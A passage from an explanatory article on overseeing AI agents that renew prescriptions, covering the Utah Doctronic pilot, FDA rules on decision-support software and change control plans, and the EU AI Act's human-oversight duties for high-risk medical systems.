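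Withdrawing a permission also affects patients who already have the drug. Utah took flecainide off Doctronic's formulary, which stops new automatic renewals. A patient who received a 90-day supply the day before would still have nearly three months of tablets, and no doctor would have been alerted to the concern. When the tablets run out, the agent will not renew them, and an abnormal heart rhythm may return if the patient stops taking the drug. Whoever withdraws the permission should therefore list every patient with a current supply and have a clinician contact them.

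A change to the agent needs as much care as a change to a rule. If a company replaces the language model that interprets patients' answers, every rule keeps its version number, but the rules may receive different facts. At a minimum, the company should repeat the comparison on past conversations and temporarily return the affected drugs to full review.

### Legal duties in the United States and Europe

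American federal law has no general requirement that a doctor approve what a medical agent does. Human oversight matters mainly in deciding which software counts as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a device if, among other conditions, it advises health professionals and lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. Software that adjusts a ventilator by itself or advises patients directly doesn't qualify for the exemption.

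An agent that renews prescriptions without a doctor would seem to fail the same test, but the FDA has not intervened so far. In January it declined to comment and said the matter was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the agency had signalled it did not plan to intervene. Utah can waive its own licensing rules but not federal law, so this part of the pilot depends on the FDA's continued restraint.

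If software counts as a device, its manufacturer generally needs new clearance or approval before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It can avoid repeated applications with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA authorises along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, their likely benefits and risks, and how the manufacturer will develop and test them. The maker of an insulin controller might get advance permission to retrain its glucose predictor each year, provided each version passes a stated test. A plan can't normally cover a new purpose, such as treating children with a device intended for adults.

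The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets more explicit duties. It requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A hospital that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

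High-risk systems include those that triage emergency patients and AI in medical devices that require outside assessment. An amendment has postponed the EU AI Act's duties for these systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The EU's medical-device rules apply in the meantime.

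The Act treats software changes much as the FDA does. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the maker described the change in advance and the original assessment covered it. This gives hospitals and suppliers a practical reason to plan revisions before release. If the first application explains how a dosing limit will follow each new edition of its guideline, and which tests every revision must pass, updating the limit need not require a new assessment. The plan should also include an emergency restriction, so that nobody has to leave a dangerous rule in force to comply with the law.
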